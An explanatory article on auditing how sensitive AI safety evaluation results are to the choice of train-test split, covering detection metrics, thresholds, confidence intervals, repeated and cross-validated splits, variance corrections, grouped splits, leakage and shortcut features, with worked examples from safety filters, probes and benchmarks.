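# Sensitivity audits of AI safety results that rest on a single train-test split

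## What does a safety result from a single split rest on?

Developers and outside researchers test AI systems for safety by giving them a set of inputs and counting how often the outcome is bad. The inputs may be requests for help with a cyberattack, web pages with hidden instructions, or records of what an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) did on a task. Studies usually report the count as a single number or verdict, the headline result, such as "the filter catches 92% of harmful requests". This result depends on the *split*, the division of a dataset into items used to build or tune a system and items used to test it. Many studies split their data only once and report that result.

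A *sensitivity audit* reanalyzes a single-split safety result using other choices that a competent researcher could defend, including a different train-test split, and reports whether the conclusion changes.

### Training, validation and test items

Training items are used to set a system's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, and test items are used to measure how well the finished system works. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) explains that the two must stay separate because a system can do arbitrarily well on the data it was trained on. In the extreme case, a lookup table that stores every training prompt with its correct label makes no errors on those prompts but is useless on any other. Data leakage, the presence of test items among the training items, usually makes the measured quality too high.

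Developers also set aside validation items, which they use to decide which of several versions to keep, when to stop training, and where to put a cut-off. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) concludes that validation data therefore cannot also give an independent evaluation, and that developers should use the test data only once, at the end. If a team tries ten versions of a filter and keeps the one with the best test score, it has partly selected for luck with those particular items, even though it never trained on them. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (2022) adds that practitioners often fail to distinguish the terms "validation set" and "test set", so a reader has to check how a paper used each set.

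The safety benchmark in *Beyond Plausible Prediction* (2026) has separate sets of 30,000 examples for training, 1,000 "DEV" examples for choosing the configuration, and 3,000 examples for testing. Its rules forbid fitting, selection or tuning on the test examples. Proportions vary between studies. *PRAISE* (2026), a workflow for scientists who want to run published AI models, gives 80:20 as the convention for training and test items, or 64:16:20 with a validation set, but notes that there is no consensus. Researchers often assign items to these sets at random, using a seed, a number that makes the draw repeatable. A different seed would put different items in the test set, and the measured rate would probably change a little by chance alone.

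### From item scores to a safety claim

The following example is invented. A company has 600 prompts, each with a correct label of harmful or harmless. It trains a filter on 400 of them and keeps 200 for testing, 100 harmful and 100 harmless, drawn at random with one seed. For every prompt the filter puts out a score between 0 and 1, and a higher score means that the prompt looks more like the harmful ones in training. The company sets the *decision threshold*, the score above which the filter blocks a prompt, at 0.50. The test gives these counts:

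| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 92 | 8 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The company will make a safety claim only if the filter's summary score reaches a *pass mark* of 90% detection. The filter reaches 92%, and the company announces that the filter has passed.

Several summary scores can come out of the same table:

- The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the filter flags: 92%.
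- The false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that it flags: 3%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and precision, where precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful (92 of 95 here, which makes F1 about 0.944).
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful items flagged and the share of harmless items let through: 0.945.
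- AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half.

Calculating AUROC requires the individual scores, not just the four counts above. It runs from 0.5 for scores that carry no information to 1 for a perfect ranking and, unlike the other measures, doesn't depend on a threshold. *CT0* (2026), which describes a set of models for cybersecurity, reports both kinds of figure. Its fast filter screened 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests, all written in an adversarial style, and reached an AUROC of 0.966. At a threshold of 0.3, it had a detection rate of 88.9% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. Another threshold would have changed both rates. Both affect the filter's users. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, explains that false alarms block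 legitimate work and misses let unsafe content through.

F1 can rank a model that has some ability to detect unsafe behavior below a program that has none. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Of its 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a detection rate of 1 and a precision of 0.527. If a share π of the items is unsafe, such a program gets F1 = 2π/(1 + π), which is 0.690 here. Five of the 21 models tested had a lower F1, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. The program's balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as a coin toss would get. The choice of summary score can therefore change which system looks safer, even when the split stays the same.

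The result also depends on how the threshold is chosen. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) picks the threshold with the highest F1 on the official validation set of each benchmark that has one, and keeps it fixed for the test. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) uses 0.5 for every model, so that no model benefits from a cut-off tuned to suit it. Both methods are defensible, unlike choosing the threshold by looking at the test errors, which fits the decision rule to that one benchmark. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes this point about detectors of harmful requests.

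Pass marks vary as well. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, assigns one of five grades based on the percentage of responses that are violating. "Excellent" requires at most 0.1%. The lower grades depend on a reference score. A system with no more than half the reference's violation rate is "Very Good", and one with at least three times the rate is "Poor". A system could therefore move between these lower grades if MLCommons changed the reference, even with the same answers.

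Often a safety result has no stated pass mark and rests on a comparison instead. Anthropic's *Claude 4 1 System Card* reported harmless responses to 98.76% of violating requests for Claude Opus 4.1, against 97.27% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4, and concluded that the newer model "more reliably refuses" them. The gain is about 1.5 percentage points, but it looks larger when expressed as failures, which fell by more than half, from 2.73% to 1.24%.

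Any such rate is less direct evidence of safety in use than it appears. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of items with a good or bad outcome, typically reported without a confidence interval. They prefer to call this proportion an observed frequency rather than a probability of harm, because it describes how a system responded to certain prompts. They also point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the actual harm.

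### Fitted results and fixed-sample results

The invented filter is a *fitted result*, meaning that someone used part of the data to build the thing being tested. So are a probe, which is a small classifier that takes a model's internal activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) as input, and a fine-tuning defence, which gives a model extra training so that it resists attacks. In all three cases, the result depends on both parts of the split. The company would have built a slightly different filter from different training items, and it would have measured a different rate for the same filter on different test items.

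*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a careful split of this kind, for probes that detect cyberattack requests to Google's Gemini models. Its training, validation and test sets share no prompts and contain different kinds of prompts. The harmless but suspicious-looking requests used to check for false alarms are unrelated to coding in the validation set and all about coding in the test set, so the researchers could not tune a threshold on the kind of prompt they would report results for. This is a harder test than a random split, and it measures something different, which is how well the probe handles a change of material.

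Some projects have too little data for separate training, validation and test sets. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) deliberately uses no separate validation set for its main results, because a developer with only a few recorded cases of misbehaviour would want to train on all of them. It does reshuffle the splits, using ten random seeds for most of its models.

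In a *fixed-sample result*, a finished model answers a fixed list of items, a *judge* (a person, a rule or another model) labels the answers, and the evaluator adds up the labels without fitting anything. Anthropic's recent safety reporting contains many results of this type. Its *Transparency Hub* describes a test of Claude Sonnet 5.5's political even-handedness with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 bases part of its case on how often the model responded harmlessly to single harmful requests and how often it refused benign ones. The samples can be small. Wang and colleagues ran 300 items from InjecAgent, which tests whether agents obey instructions planted in their inputs, and all 44 base behaviours in the public test split of AgentHarm, which measures how far an agent will carry out a harmful task.

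A fixed-sample result has no training half, so only the choice of test items matters. It still involves a single split, because the evaluator chose one set of test items from all the similar items that could have been used. From here on, "single split" covers both fitted and fixed-sample results. Although the evaluator of a fixed-sample result fitted nothing, the model's developer trained it on a great deal of text, much of it from the internet, and Yu and colleagues warn that this text may already include the supposedly unseen test items.

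Although one split tells little about other splits, a benchmark may keep it fixed so that results can be reproduced exactly. Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018) gave this reason in *The UCR Time Series Archive* for a collection of datasets that has nothing to do with AI safety but had been criticized for keeping a single split. If one team reports an accuracy from randomly drawn splits and another team reimplements the method and gets a slightly lower figure, nobody can tell whether the gap is due to chance or a bug. With one fixed split and a deterministic algorithm, any gap signals a mistake. Dau and colleagues regarded the fixed split as a minimum check, and say that it never stopped anyone from pooling the items and dividing them again. This seems right, because a fixed split is good for comparing implementations but cannot show how much the result depends on which items landed on each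 side.

### Recomputing, auditing and replicating

Reproducibility, replicability and robustness are easy to confuse, partly because scientists have used the words interchangeably. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collected their own data. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) use a scheme that also includes robustness, which means that a finding holds on the same data under a different analysis. A sensitivity audit tests robustness in this sense.

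| Check | Data | Analysis | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputing | Same | Same | An error, or a missing detail in the report |
| Sensitivity audit | Same | Varied | A conclusion that depends on the analyst's choices |
| Replication | New | Similar | A finding peculiar to the original data, or a chance result |

Three large projects, published together in *Nature* in April 2026, carried out these checks on the social and behavioural sciences. *Investigating the Reproducibility of the Social and Behavioural Sciences*, by Gay, Miske and colleagues, recomputed results from 143 papers and rated 53.6% of the papers as precisely reproducible. For *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts per study independently reanalysed the original data of 100 studies. According to *Same Data, Divergent Results*, a summary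 by CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), 74% of these reanalyses reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original effect size. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) tested 274 claims on new data and found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 151 of them (55.1%). The projects used different samples and criteria, so the percentages do not show which check is hardest to pass. The robustness results do show that a reanalysis can reach the original conclusion without coming close to the original effect size.

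Some results can be recomputed with a single multiplication. To estimate how often a model complies with harmful requests in real use, Yu and colleagues multiply the share of such requests that it fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain them. For violence and extremism, their table lists a refusal rate of 0.806 and a prevalence of 0.0079, which give a product of about 0.0015, but the table prints 0.0115. For sexual content, the inputs give 0.0090 and the table prints 0.0012. Swapping the two prevalences makes both printed products correct, so the values were probably entered in the wrong rows. Their broader point, that exposure can differ greatly between categories with fairly similar refusal rates, holds either way.

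*ASSERT* (2026), a method for auditing generative AI, shows that a result can be stable when rerun and still depend on the analysis choices behind it. It measured how often a system behaved acceptably on four safety concepts, including deception and responses to people in crisis. Each measurement followed one *specification*, a complete set of analysis choices. Rerunning the same specification changed the reported rate by only a few points. For crisis response, switching from a natural mixture of ways of prompting the system to the worst of them changed the rate by more than 30 points, and changing the scoring rule moved it by 8.

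For the invented filter, recomputing would mean rerunning the company's script on the 200 stored scores and getting 92 detections and 3 false alarms again. Replication would mean collecting new prompts. An auditor would keep the same 600 prompts and try other defensible specifications. One way is a *split swap*, which exchanges, redraws or regroups the training and test items. For a fitted result, this means retraining the filter each time. If detection fell below 90% under one of these specifications, the verdict would *flip* from pass to fail.

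## Would another random split give the same result?

The invented filter caught 92 of 100 harmful test prompts, so it passed its 90% threshold. A different seed could have changed this result by changing which prompts were used for training and which for testing. Training also has random steps, such as setting a network's starting parameters, so two filters trained on the same 400 prompts can differ. *Towards Inferential Reproducibility of Machine Learning Research* (Hagmann, Meier and Riezler, 2023) traces this randomness down to the order in which a graphics processor adds numbers, and notes that some of it remains even when data, settings and hardware are identical.

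### How precise is 92 out of 100?

The effect of the test items is the easiest to calculate. We can treat the filter as fixed and the 100 harmful test prompts as a random draw from a large supply of similar prompts. If the filter's true detection rate is p, the standard error (the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of prompts. With p = 0.92 and n = 100, this is 2.7 percentage points. The exact 95% interval, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation, runs from about 85% to 96.5%.

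The pass mark lies well inside that interval, so the test does not establish that the filter's true rate meets it. A filter with a true rate of exactly 90% would catch 92 or more of 100 prompts about 32% of the time. One with a true rate of 88%, which ought to fail, would still catch that many about 14% of the time. The filter would have to catch 96 of the 100 prompts to lift the lower end of the interval above 90%. If it kept catching 92%, the company would need roughly 700 harmful test prompts to reach the same bound. The false-alarm rate is also uncertain, since 3 in 100 has an exact interval from about 0.6% to 8.5%.

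For a fixed-sample result, where the evaluator trains nothing, this calculation covers all the uncertainty from the choice of items. A measured rate of 50% would have a standard error of 7.5 points on the 44 AgentHarm behaviours that Wang and colleagues used, and 2.9 points on their 300 InjecAgent items. Both figures assume that the items are independent.

### What retraining adds

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, kept the test set fixed and redrew the training items. They used nine chemistry datasets, with tasks such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. For each dataset, they drew ten bootstrap samples of the training set (random draws with replacement, of the same size as the original), trained one classifier on each, and compared all 45 pairs of classifiers. The two classifiers in a pair differed in accuracy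 by only 1.3 to 4.2 points on average, but they disagreed about the label of 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules.

Such disagreement, known as prediction churn, can occur even when the score is stable, because errors on some inputs replace errors on others. Two versions of the invented filter could each catch 92 of the same 100 harmful prompts but miss entirely different ones, so they would disagree on 16 prompts. A company that reports only the detection rate would see no change, but an attacker whose prompt failed against the old version might succeed against the new one. The chemistry figures don't measure churn in safety filters, which often start from a large pretrained model. Measuring it requires only retraining the filter once more and comparing the two lists of labels.

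Prastalo and Jablonka also reduced churn by 40% to 54% on every dataset by averaging five networks, each trained on a different bootstrap sample. Averaging five networks trained on the same sample from different random starting points had no consistent effect. This suggests that the choice of training items caused much of the disagreement, at least for their small datasets of 304 to 4,658 training molecules.

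Some researchers retrain several times on one fixed split and report the spread as the uncertainty of their result. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) tested how much this helps, using simulated data and 20 training runs per split. For one type of model, averaging the 20 runs reduced the variance of the measured error as much as a test set 2.3 times as large would have. For a small neural network the factor was 2.1, and for two other model types it was 1.0, meaning no gain. The runs all share the same training and test items, so averaging them removes only the randomness of training.

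### Exchanging, redrawing and cross-validating

In the simplest split swap, the auditor trains on the old test items and tests on the old training items. With 400 training items and 200 test items, this also halves the training data. If the filter trained on 200 prompts then caught only 87% of the harmful test prompts, the auditor couldn't tell whether the original split had been lucky or the new filter had seen too few examples.

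An auditor can avoid this by dividing the 600 prompts into three groups of 200, one of which is the original test set. The auditor trains three filters, each on two of the groups, and tests each on the remaining group. Each filter trains on 400 prompts, as the original did, and each prompt is used once for testing. This is three-fold cross-validation. More generally, k-fold cross-validation divides the data into k groups, or folds, and trains each model on (k − 1)/k of the data.

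If each group holds 100 harmful prompts, the three tests together cover 300. At a pooled detection rate of 92%, the standard error falls from 2.7 to about 1.6 points. The pass mark would still be less than two standard errors away, so even a full cross-validation that reproduced the headline result exactly would not firmly support the 90% claim.

The third option is to redraw the split many times with different seeds and the same proportions. This produces a distribution of results, and the auditor can see where the published result falls within it. It also gives the auditor more chances to pick a convenient seed, which is a reason to fix the list of seeds in advance. Auditors can combine this method with k-fold cross-validation by running the cross-validation several times with different groupings.

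### Why repeated splits are not independent

Twenty random splits of one dataset are not twenty separate studies because, as *Beyond Differences* (2026) explains, the test sets share items and the training sets can too. With 600 prompts, two random test sets of 200 share about 67 prompts, and the two training sets of 400 share about 267. Cross-validation uses test sets that don't overlap, but with three folds, any two filters still share half their training prompts.

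The usual formula for the variance of an average of J results is S²/J, where S² is the variance among them. It assumes that the results are independent, so it gives too small a value here. If each split's result has variance σ² and any two results have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/J), which never falls below ρσ² however many splits the auditor runs. S² also underestimates σ², because it reflects only what differs between splits and equals (1 − ρ)σ² on average. Correcting for both problems gives an estimated variance of (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ))S² for the average.

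The correlation is unknown, and the standard correction for this problem estimates it from the sizes of the two sets. It comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, who objected that most significance tests in machine learning ignored the variability due to the choice of training set. Setting ρ to the share of the data used for testing gives

variance of the average = (1/J + n_test/n_train) × S²

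Suppose an auditor retrains the invented filter on J = 20 random splits and finds an average detection rate of 92%, with a standard deviation of S = 3 percentage points between splits. The ratio of test to training items is 200/400 = 0.5.

| | Variance of the average | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | (1/20) × 9 = 0.45 | 0.67 points | 90.6% to 93.4% |
| Corrected | (1/20 + 0.5) × 9 = 4.95 | 2.2 points | 87.3% to 96.7% |

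The correction changes the verdict, because the interval now extends almost three points below the pass mark instead of lying entirely above it. Running 1,000 splits instead of 20 would lower the corrected standard error only from 2.2 to 2.1 points, because the 0.5 in the correction does not shrink as J grows. More data would help. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026), a study that predicts cognitive scores from brain scans, likewise notes that only more subjects raise the test statistic in its own tests.

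The effect can be just as large in comparisons of two systems. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which one algorithm beats another by an average of 0.025 over 50 splits, with a standard deviation of 0.040 and one test item for every nine training items. An ordinary paired t-test gives p = 0.000055, but the corrected test gives p = 0.091, above the usual 0.05 cut-off.

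The correction is an approximation. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for every kind of data, so any test has to trade bias against variance. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) describes the correction as conservative, meaning it tends to make intervals too wide, but that may not always be true. *Beyond Differences* instead estimates ρ from the overlap between splits, weighted by how much of the variation comes from the test draw. If 80% of the invented filter's variation came from the test draw, this method would give ρ = 0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.40 rather than 0.33, and a standard error of 2.5 points rather than 2.2. But the method's simplifications also push the estimate upwards, so the two figures are better read as a range.

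### What averaging over splits can and cannot remove

Averaging over many splits removes the luck of one particular division, such as a test set that happened to receive the easiest prompts, but not the luck or bias in how the company collected the 600 prompts. If they all came from one web forum, every test set will contain only prompts from that forum, and a prompt with the wrong label will keep it in every split. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* likewise acknowledges that, for its four collections of software projects, the correction deals with repetitions on the same projects but does not turn a fixed dataset into a sample of organizations.

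The average also differs slightly in meaning from the headline result. Each split produces its own filter, so the average measures how well the company's training recipe works with 400 prompts of this kind. The company ships a single filter, which may be better or worse than the average.

The central limit theorem lets statisticians put bell-curve intervals around averages, but its standard form assumes independent terms. Fava (2025), in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, proves a version for averages over repeated splits and cross-validation, where the terms are dependent because each item is used for training in some rounds and testing in others. The model can be of any complexity. The main requirement is that the trained model approaches some limit as the data grow, though it can do so at any speed and the limit need not be a good model. The resulting interval is for the average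 performance, on new items from the same source, of the models the analyst actually trained.

This makes cross-validation a sounder basis for a pass mark than a single split, since it tests on every item and still uses most of the data for training. But Fava's theorem has an exception for comparisons between two models, where the ordinary interval can be too narrow, and he develops a separate method for them. Many safety results are claims that one system is safer than another, so an auditor can't simply apply the ordinary interval to them. The theorem also applies to large samples, and some safety tests have only a few dozen items.

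### What repeated splits have found

In *We Need to Talk about Standard Splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) re-examined nine part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word in a sentence as a noun, verb and so on. Their developers had published them between 2000 and 2018, each claiming the best result so far on the same widely used split. Gorman and Bedrick reproduced the results on that split, but some of the rankings did not hold up reliably on randomly generated splits. They recommended random splits for evaluation, though Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) replied in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* that random splits also make systems look better than they are.

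A more extreme case comes from political science. In 2019, Anastasopoulos and Whitford published a guide to machine learning for scholars of public administration. Their example was a classifier that detects whether a government agency's tweet concerns its moral reputation. They had 200 labelled tweets, trained on 140, tested on 60 with a single seed, and reported a precision of 86.7%. They then used the classifier to label 26,402 further tweets. de Vos and Verberne (2021), in *Small data problems in political research*, reran the original code and got exactly the published result. They then repeated the experiment with 1,000 seeds and changed nothing else:

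- Precision ranged from 0.3 to 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.14.
- The average was 0.67 according to their text and 0.69 according to their table.
- Only 6 of the 1,000 seeds matched or beat the published figure.

De Vos and Verberne conclude that the model is unstable. A rough calculation suggests that the small test set alone explains much of the spread in precision. About 25 of the 60 test tweets would be about moral reputation, and the classifier found 30% of these on average, which is seven or eight tweets. At a precision of 0.69, it must have flagged about 11 tweets. A proportion of 0.69 measured on 11 items has a standard error of 0.14, the same as the observed standard deviation. Precision would therefore have varied widely even if the classifier had never changed. The fall in average precision from 0.87 to below 0.7 holds whether or not this explanation is right, and it matters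 more to anyone who relied on the 26,402 labels. Changing how the program prepared the text left median precision between 0.59 and 0.71.

Other findings have held up much better. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) looked for patterns in the mistakes of a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In their main experiment, the model had to find a code in a document full of linked tables, and it got 102 of 160 questions right. They listed ten properties that a question might have, such as needing a long chain of lookups. They then searched half of the questions for properties that went with more or fewer errors, and checked the patterns they found on the other half.

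Searching through many properties will turn up some large differences by chance. To guard against this, Repantis and colleagues created decoys, copies of the properties whose yes/no labels they had shuffled among the questions. A real property moved on to the second half only if its difference in error rates exceeded a threshold set with the decoys. There the difference had to point the same way and reach at least ten points. Six properties passed. The researchers then repeated the analysis with 200 split seeds, using the same stored answers:

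| Property of the question | Error rate with it | Error rate without it | Splits that confirmed it, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long chain of lookups | 65.0% | 7.5% | 200 |
| Long chain and indirect question | 72.5% | 24.2% | 198 |
| Long chain and confusable rows | 62.5% | 27.5% | 179 |
| Needed rows near the end of their tables | 22.5% | 50.0% | 144 |
| Long chain and flattened formatting | 57.5% | 29.2% | 138 |
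| Long chain, indirect question and confusable rows | 70.0% | 31.4% | 132 |

The main finding, that long chains cause trouble, does not depend on the split, but the weaker patterns do. A researcher using a different seed would have missed each of the last three more than a quarter of the time. The bottom row is missed partly because its group is small. The published error rates imply that only 20 of the 160 questions have all three features, and a split that leaves fewer than eight of them on either side counts as a failure to confirm.

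The original analysis found no patterns on two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. The repeated analysis also found none in 197 of 200 splits on MuSiQue and 194 of 200 on LongBench v2. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a method that rarely detects anything will find nothing under almost every seed. In simulations with samples of this size, the method detected a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time, and it needed a difference of about 36 points or more to succeed in 80% of cases. Repantis and colleagues say that repeating splits on stored answers assesses "sensitivity, not independent confirmation".

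Splits can also agree closely because of how researchers made them. In *The Safety Operator*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) studied ways to adjust a model's safety instruction so that the model refuses more harmful requests without refusing more harmless ones. They extended JailbreakBench, a set of paired harmful and harmless requests, from 100 pairs to 300 and divided these into three splits of 100. With the original instruction, Google's small Gemma 3 1B model complied with about 14% to 15% of the harmful requests in every split and wrongly refused about 18% to 19% of the harmless ones. But they had first measured how difficult each pair was for this model and then used an algorithm to balance the splits. Random splits had differed by up to 5.2 percentage points in harmful compliance and 8.0 in wrongful refusals.

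Gaps of that size are unsurprising, because with 100 requests per split and a rate of 14%, the difference between two random splits has a standard error of about 5 points. Balancing the splits is a sensible way to compare instructions, because it stops one split from being harder than another. But it also means that the agreement can't be used to estimate how much the rates would vary on a fresh set of requests. The published 95% interval for harmful compliance, 12.4% to 15.3%, doesn't measure that variation either. Dherin and colleagues calculated it from five rounds of answers to the same 100 requests, so it covers the randomness in the model's answers and in the judge. The choice of requests alone could add up to about 7 points of uncertainty either way.

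Their splits did help check for selection effects. The researchers searched for adjusted instructions that lowered both error rates on one split, then tested the candidates on another. Under two of the search methods, 10 of 11 candidates again lowered both rates. Under a third, which looked for readable text, only 31 of 65 did. Most of the individual gains were small. Only one of the 11 candidates from the search for unreadable text lowered both rates by a statistically significant amount.

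### The case for keeping one fixed split

Fixed splits are still useful despite these results. Dau and colleagues defended them because they allow exact comparison, and a fixed public split also prevents a developer from choosing a seed that gives a flattering result. This kind of selection can make almost any method look good. To demonstrate this, they invented a method that simply deletes the first quarter of every data series. It beat the standard method on all 20 datasets they chose to show, but on the full set of 85, it won by at least one percentage point on only 19.

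However, a fixed split allows exact comparison only if the algorithm gives the same result every time, as the nearest-neighbour classifier in Dau and colleagues' example does. A neural network may not, even on identical data, and a small discrepancy on a fixed split is then as hard to interpret as one between random splits. Hagmann and colleagues object more broadly that removing all variation for the sake of reproducibility limits the conclusions to "a single training configuration on a single test set". A buyer of the invented filter, for example, wants to know how it will perform on prompts that the company has not collected yet.

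A developer can report the result on the fixed split, for comparison with earlier work, along with the average over twenty random splits and its corrected standard error. If the twenty seeds are published, the results are as repeatable as those from a single seed, and anyone can check each one separately. This takes very little compute for a filter that trains in minutes. Retraining twenty times isn't feasible for a large model whose training takes weeks, so an auditor can usually vary only the test items.

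## Does the result survive when related items are kept apart?

Suppose the company built its 300 harmful prompts from 60 templates, with five prompts per template that differ only in a name or a place. A random split sends a third of the prompts to the test set. If a harmful prompt is in the test set, the chance that the other four from its template are all there too is about (1/3)⁴, or 1%. So with almost any seed, about 99 of the 100 harmful test prompts have a near-copy in the training set. An auditor could redraw the split a thousand times and get an average detection rate close to 92%, even if the filter would catch far fewer prompts from templates it wasn't trained on.

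A *grouped split* avoids this by keeping related items on the same side of the split. Here the company would train on 40 harmful templates and test on the other 20. The 100 harmful test prompts would then provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones. If the filter tends to catch or miss all of a template's prompts together, the variance of the measured rate grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts from the same template. With m = 5 and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3, and the standard error rises from 2.7 to 4.7 points.

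### Leakage and shortcuts

Leakage occurs when the training process gets information about the test items that it would not have in real use. Copied test items are the crudest form, and training prompts that share a template with test prompts are a milder one. A *shortcut* is a feature that goes with the label in the dataset but not reliably elsewhere, such as a forum signature that happens to appear under every harmful prompt. Deleting copied items removes the leakage they cause but does not remove shortcuts.

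Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, found that a popular dataset for training fake-news detectors contains both duplicate articles and cues that give away the label. The dataset pairs 21,417 genuine articles, all from the news agency Reuters, with 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. In a plain random split, 19.4% of the test articles also appeared word for word in the training set. The name "Reuters" appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier given only each article's "subject" field reached an F1 of 1.000, because the two classes had no subject labels in common.

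Removing all three defects lowered F1 only from 0.9935 to 0.9814, but Verma traces the remaining signal to editorial style, which is spread too thinly over the text to delete. Without the 1,000 most heavily weighted words, F1 was still 0.926. On LIAR, a separate dataset of short political claims, the trained models ranked true and false claims barely better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.57. Short claims differ in format from news articles, which may explain part of that drop.

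### The pneumonia X-rays

A medical example is more extreme. Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, studied a public dataset of children's chest X-rays, where the task is to tell pneumonia from normal lungs. Its creators released it with 5,216 training images, 16 validation images and 624 official test images.

Vangala and colleagues trained a classifier to separate normal from pneumonia X-rays using only each file's image dimensions, size, bytes per pixel, colour mode and compression settings, without the X-ray image itself. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation inside the training pool, but 0.496 on the official test set, about the same as guessing. The normal and pneumonia files in the training pool evidently had different processing or storage histories, and that difference did not carry over to the official test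 images.

The researchers also trained a classifier to tell which of the two sets an image came from. Its AUROC was 0.697 overall and 0.898 on normal X-rays alone. When they shuffled the set labels, the AUROC was 0.503. A search found no near-duplicates of test images in the training pool, so copied images don't explain the pattern. The released records don't contain enough information to identify the cause.

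Vangala and colleagues list two studies that pooled all the images in this dataset, split them again at random, and reported accuracies of 0.937 and 0.988. Their own ViT-B/16, an image network, had an accuracy of 0.858 on the official test set. The three figures come from different models and thresholds, so the differences between them do not measure the effect of pooling.

A rough calculation shows how pooling could have hidden the gap between the file-only classifier's scores on the training pool and the official test set. After exact duplicates are removed, 5,190 of the 5,808 images (89%) come from the training pool and 618 from the official test set, so about 89% of any random test set would carry the telltale file properties. If the classifier scored 0.992 on those images and 0.496 on the rest, its overall score would be about 0.94. It might score even higher, because its training data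 would now include some official test images. Redrawing the pooled split a thousand times would give roughly the same figure each time.

Vangala and colleagues showed that it was possible to score 0.99 on this training pool without any medical information. They did not run this pooled test or show that any of their image networks uses the shortcut. A network receives pixels, not file sizes, although compression and resizing can leave traces in the pixels.

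### Choosing what to keep together

Each way of grouping answers a different question about deployment:

| Split | What stays on one side | Question it answers for the invented filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing in particular | Does it work on more prompts from the same sources and templates? |
| By template | Prompts with the same underlying wording | Does it work when people phrase their requests in new ways? |
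| By topic | Prompts about the same subject | Does it work on kinds of harm that were absent from training? |
| By source | Prompts from the same website, author or customer | Does it work for a new customer? |
| Leave-one-dataset-out | A whole published dataset | Does it work on prompts that another team collected and labelled? |
| Adversarial | A cluster of similar items, far from the rest | How badly might it do on the least familiar part of the existing data? |

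A split by date, with older items for training and newer ones for testing, helps show whether the result will hold on future items. If a developer has tested a fine-tuning defence only on the subjects used in training, it remains unclear whether the defence works on other subjects.

Splitting data by topic can also change the class balance. Verma trained the fake-news models on some subjects and tested them on others, and the F1 of the main model fell from 0.9905 to 0.8067. But the test subjects had a different proportion of fake articles. When Verma resampled the test set to restore the original proportion, F1 was 0.9427, so most of the 18-point fall came from the class mix and a threshold that no longer suited it. Average precision, which summarizes precision over all thresholds, fell by 5.2 points. An auditor who saw only the first two F1 scores would have attributed far too much of the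 fall to the shortcut.

DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, had a much larger drop on the same test. Its F1 was 0.9995 on validation articles from the training subjects but only 0.689 on the new subjects, even with the class mix restored.

It can be hard to tell which items are related. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined safety benchmarks that pair photographs with requests. In one of them, MSSBench, each of the 578 photographs appears with more than one request and always has the same label. Grouping by request can put the same photograph in both training and test sets, so a probe can score well by memorizing the photograph's label. Grouping by photograph prevents this, and it lowered the probes' detection rates.

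The wrong grouping can make a system look worse as well as better. Zhang and colleagues also built pairs in which a harmless and a harmful request share one photograph. When these pairs are grouped by request, the photograph has one label in training and the other in the test, so a probe that has memorized the photograph gets the answer wrong.

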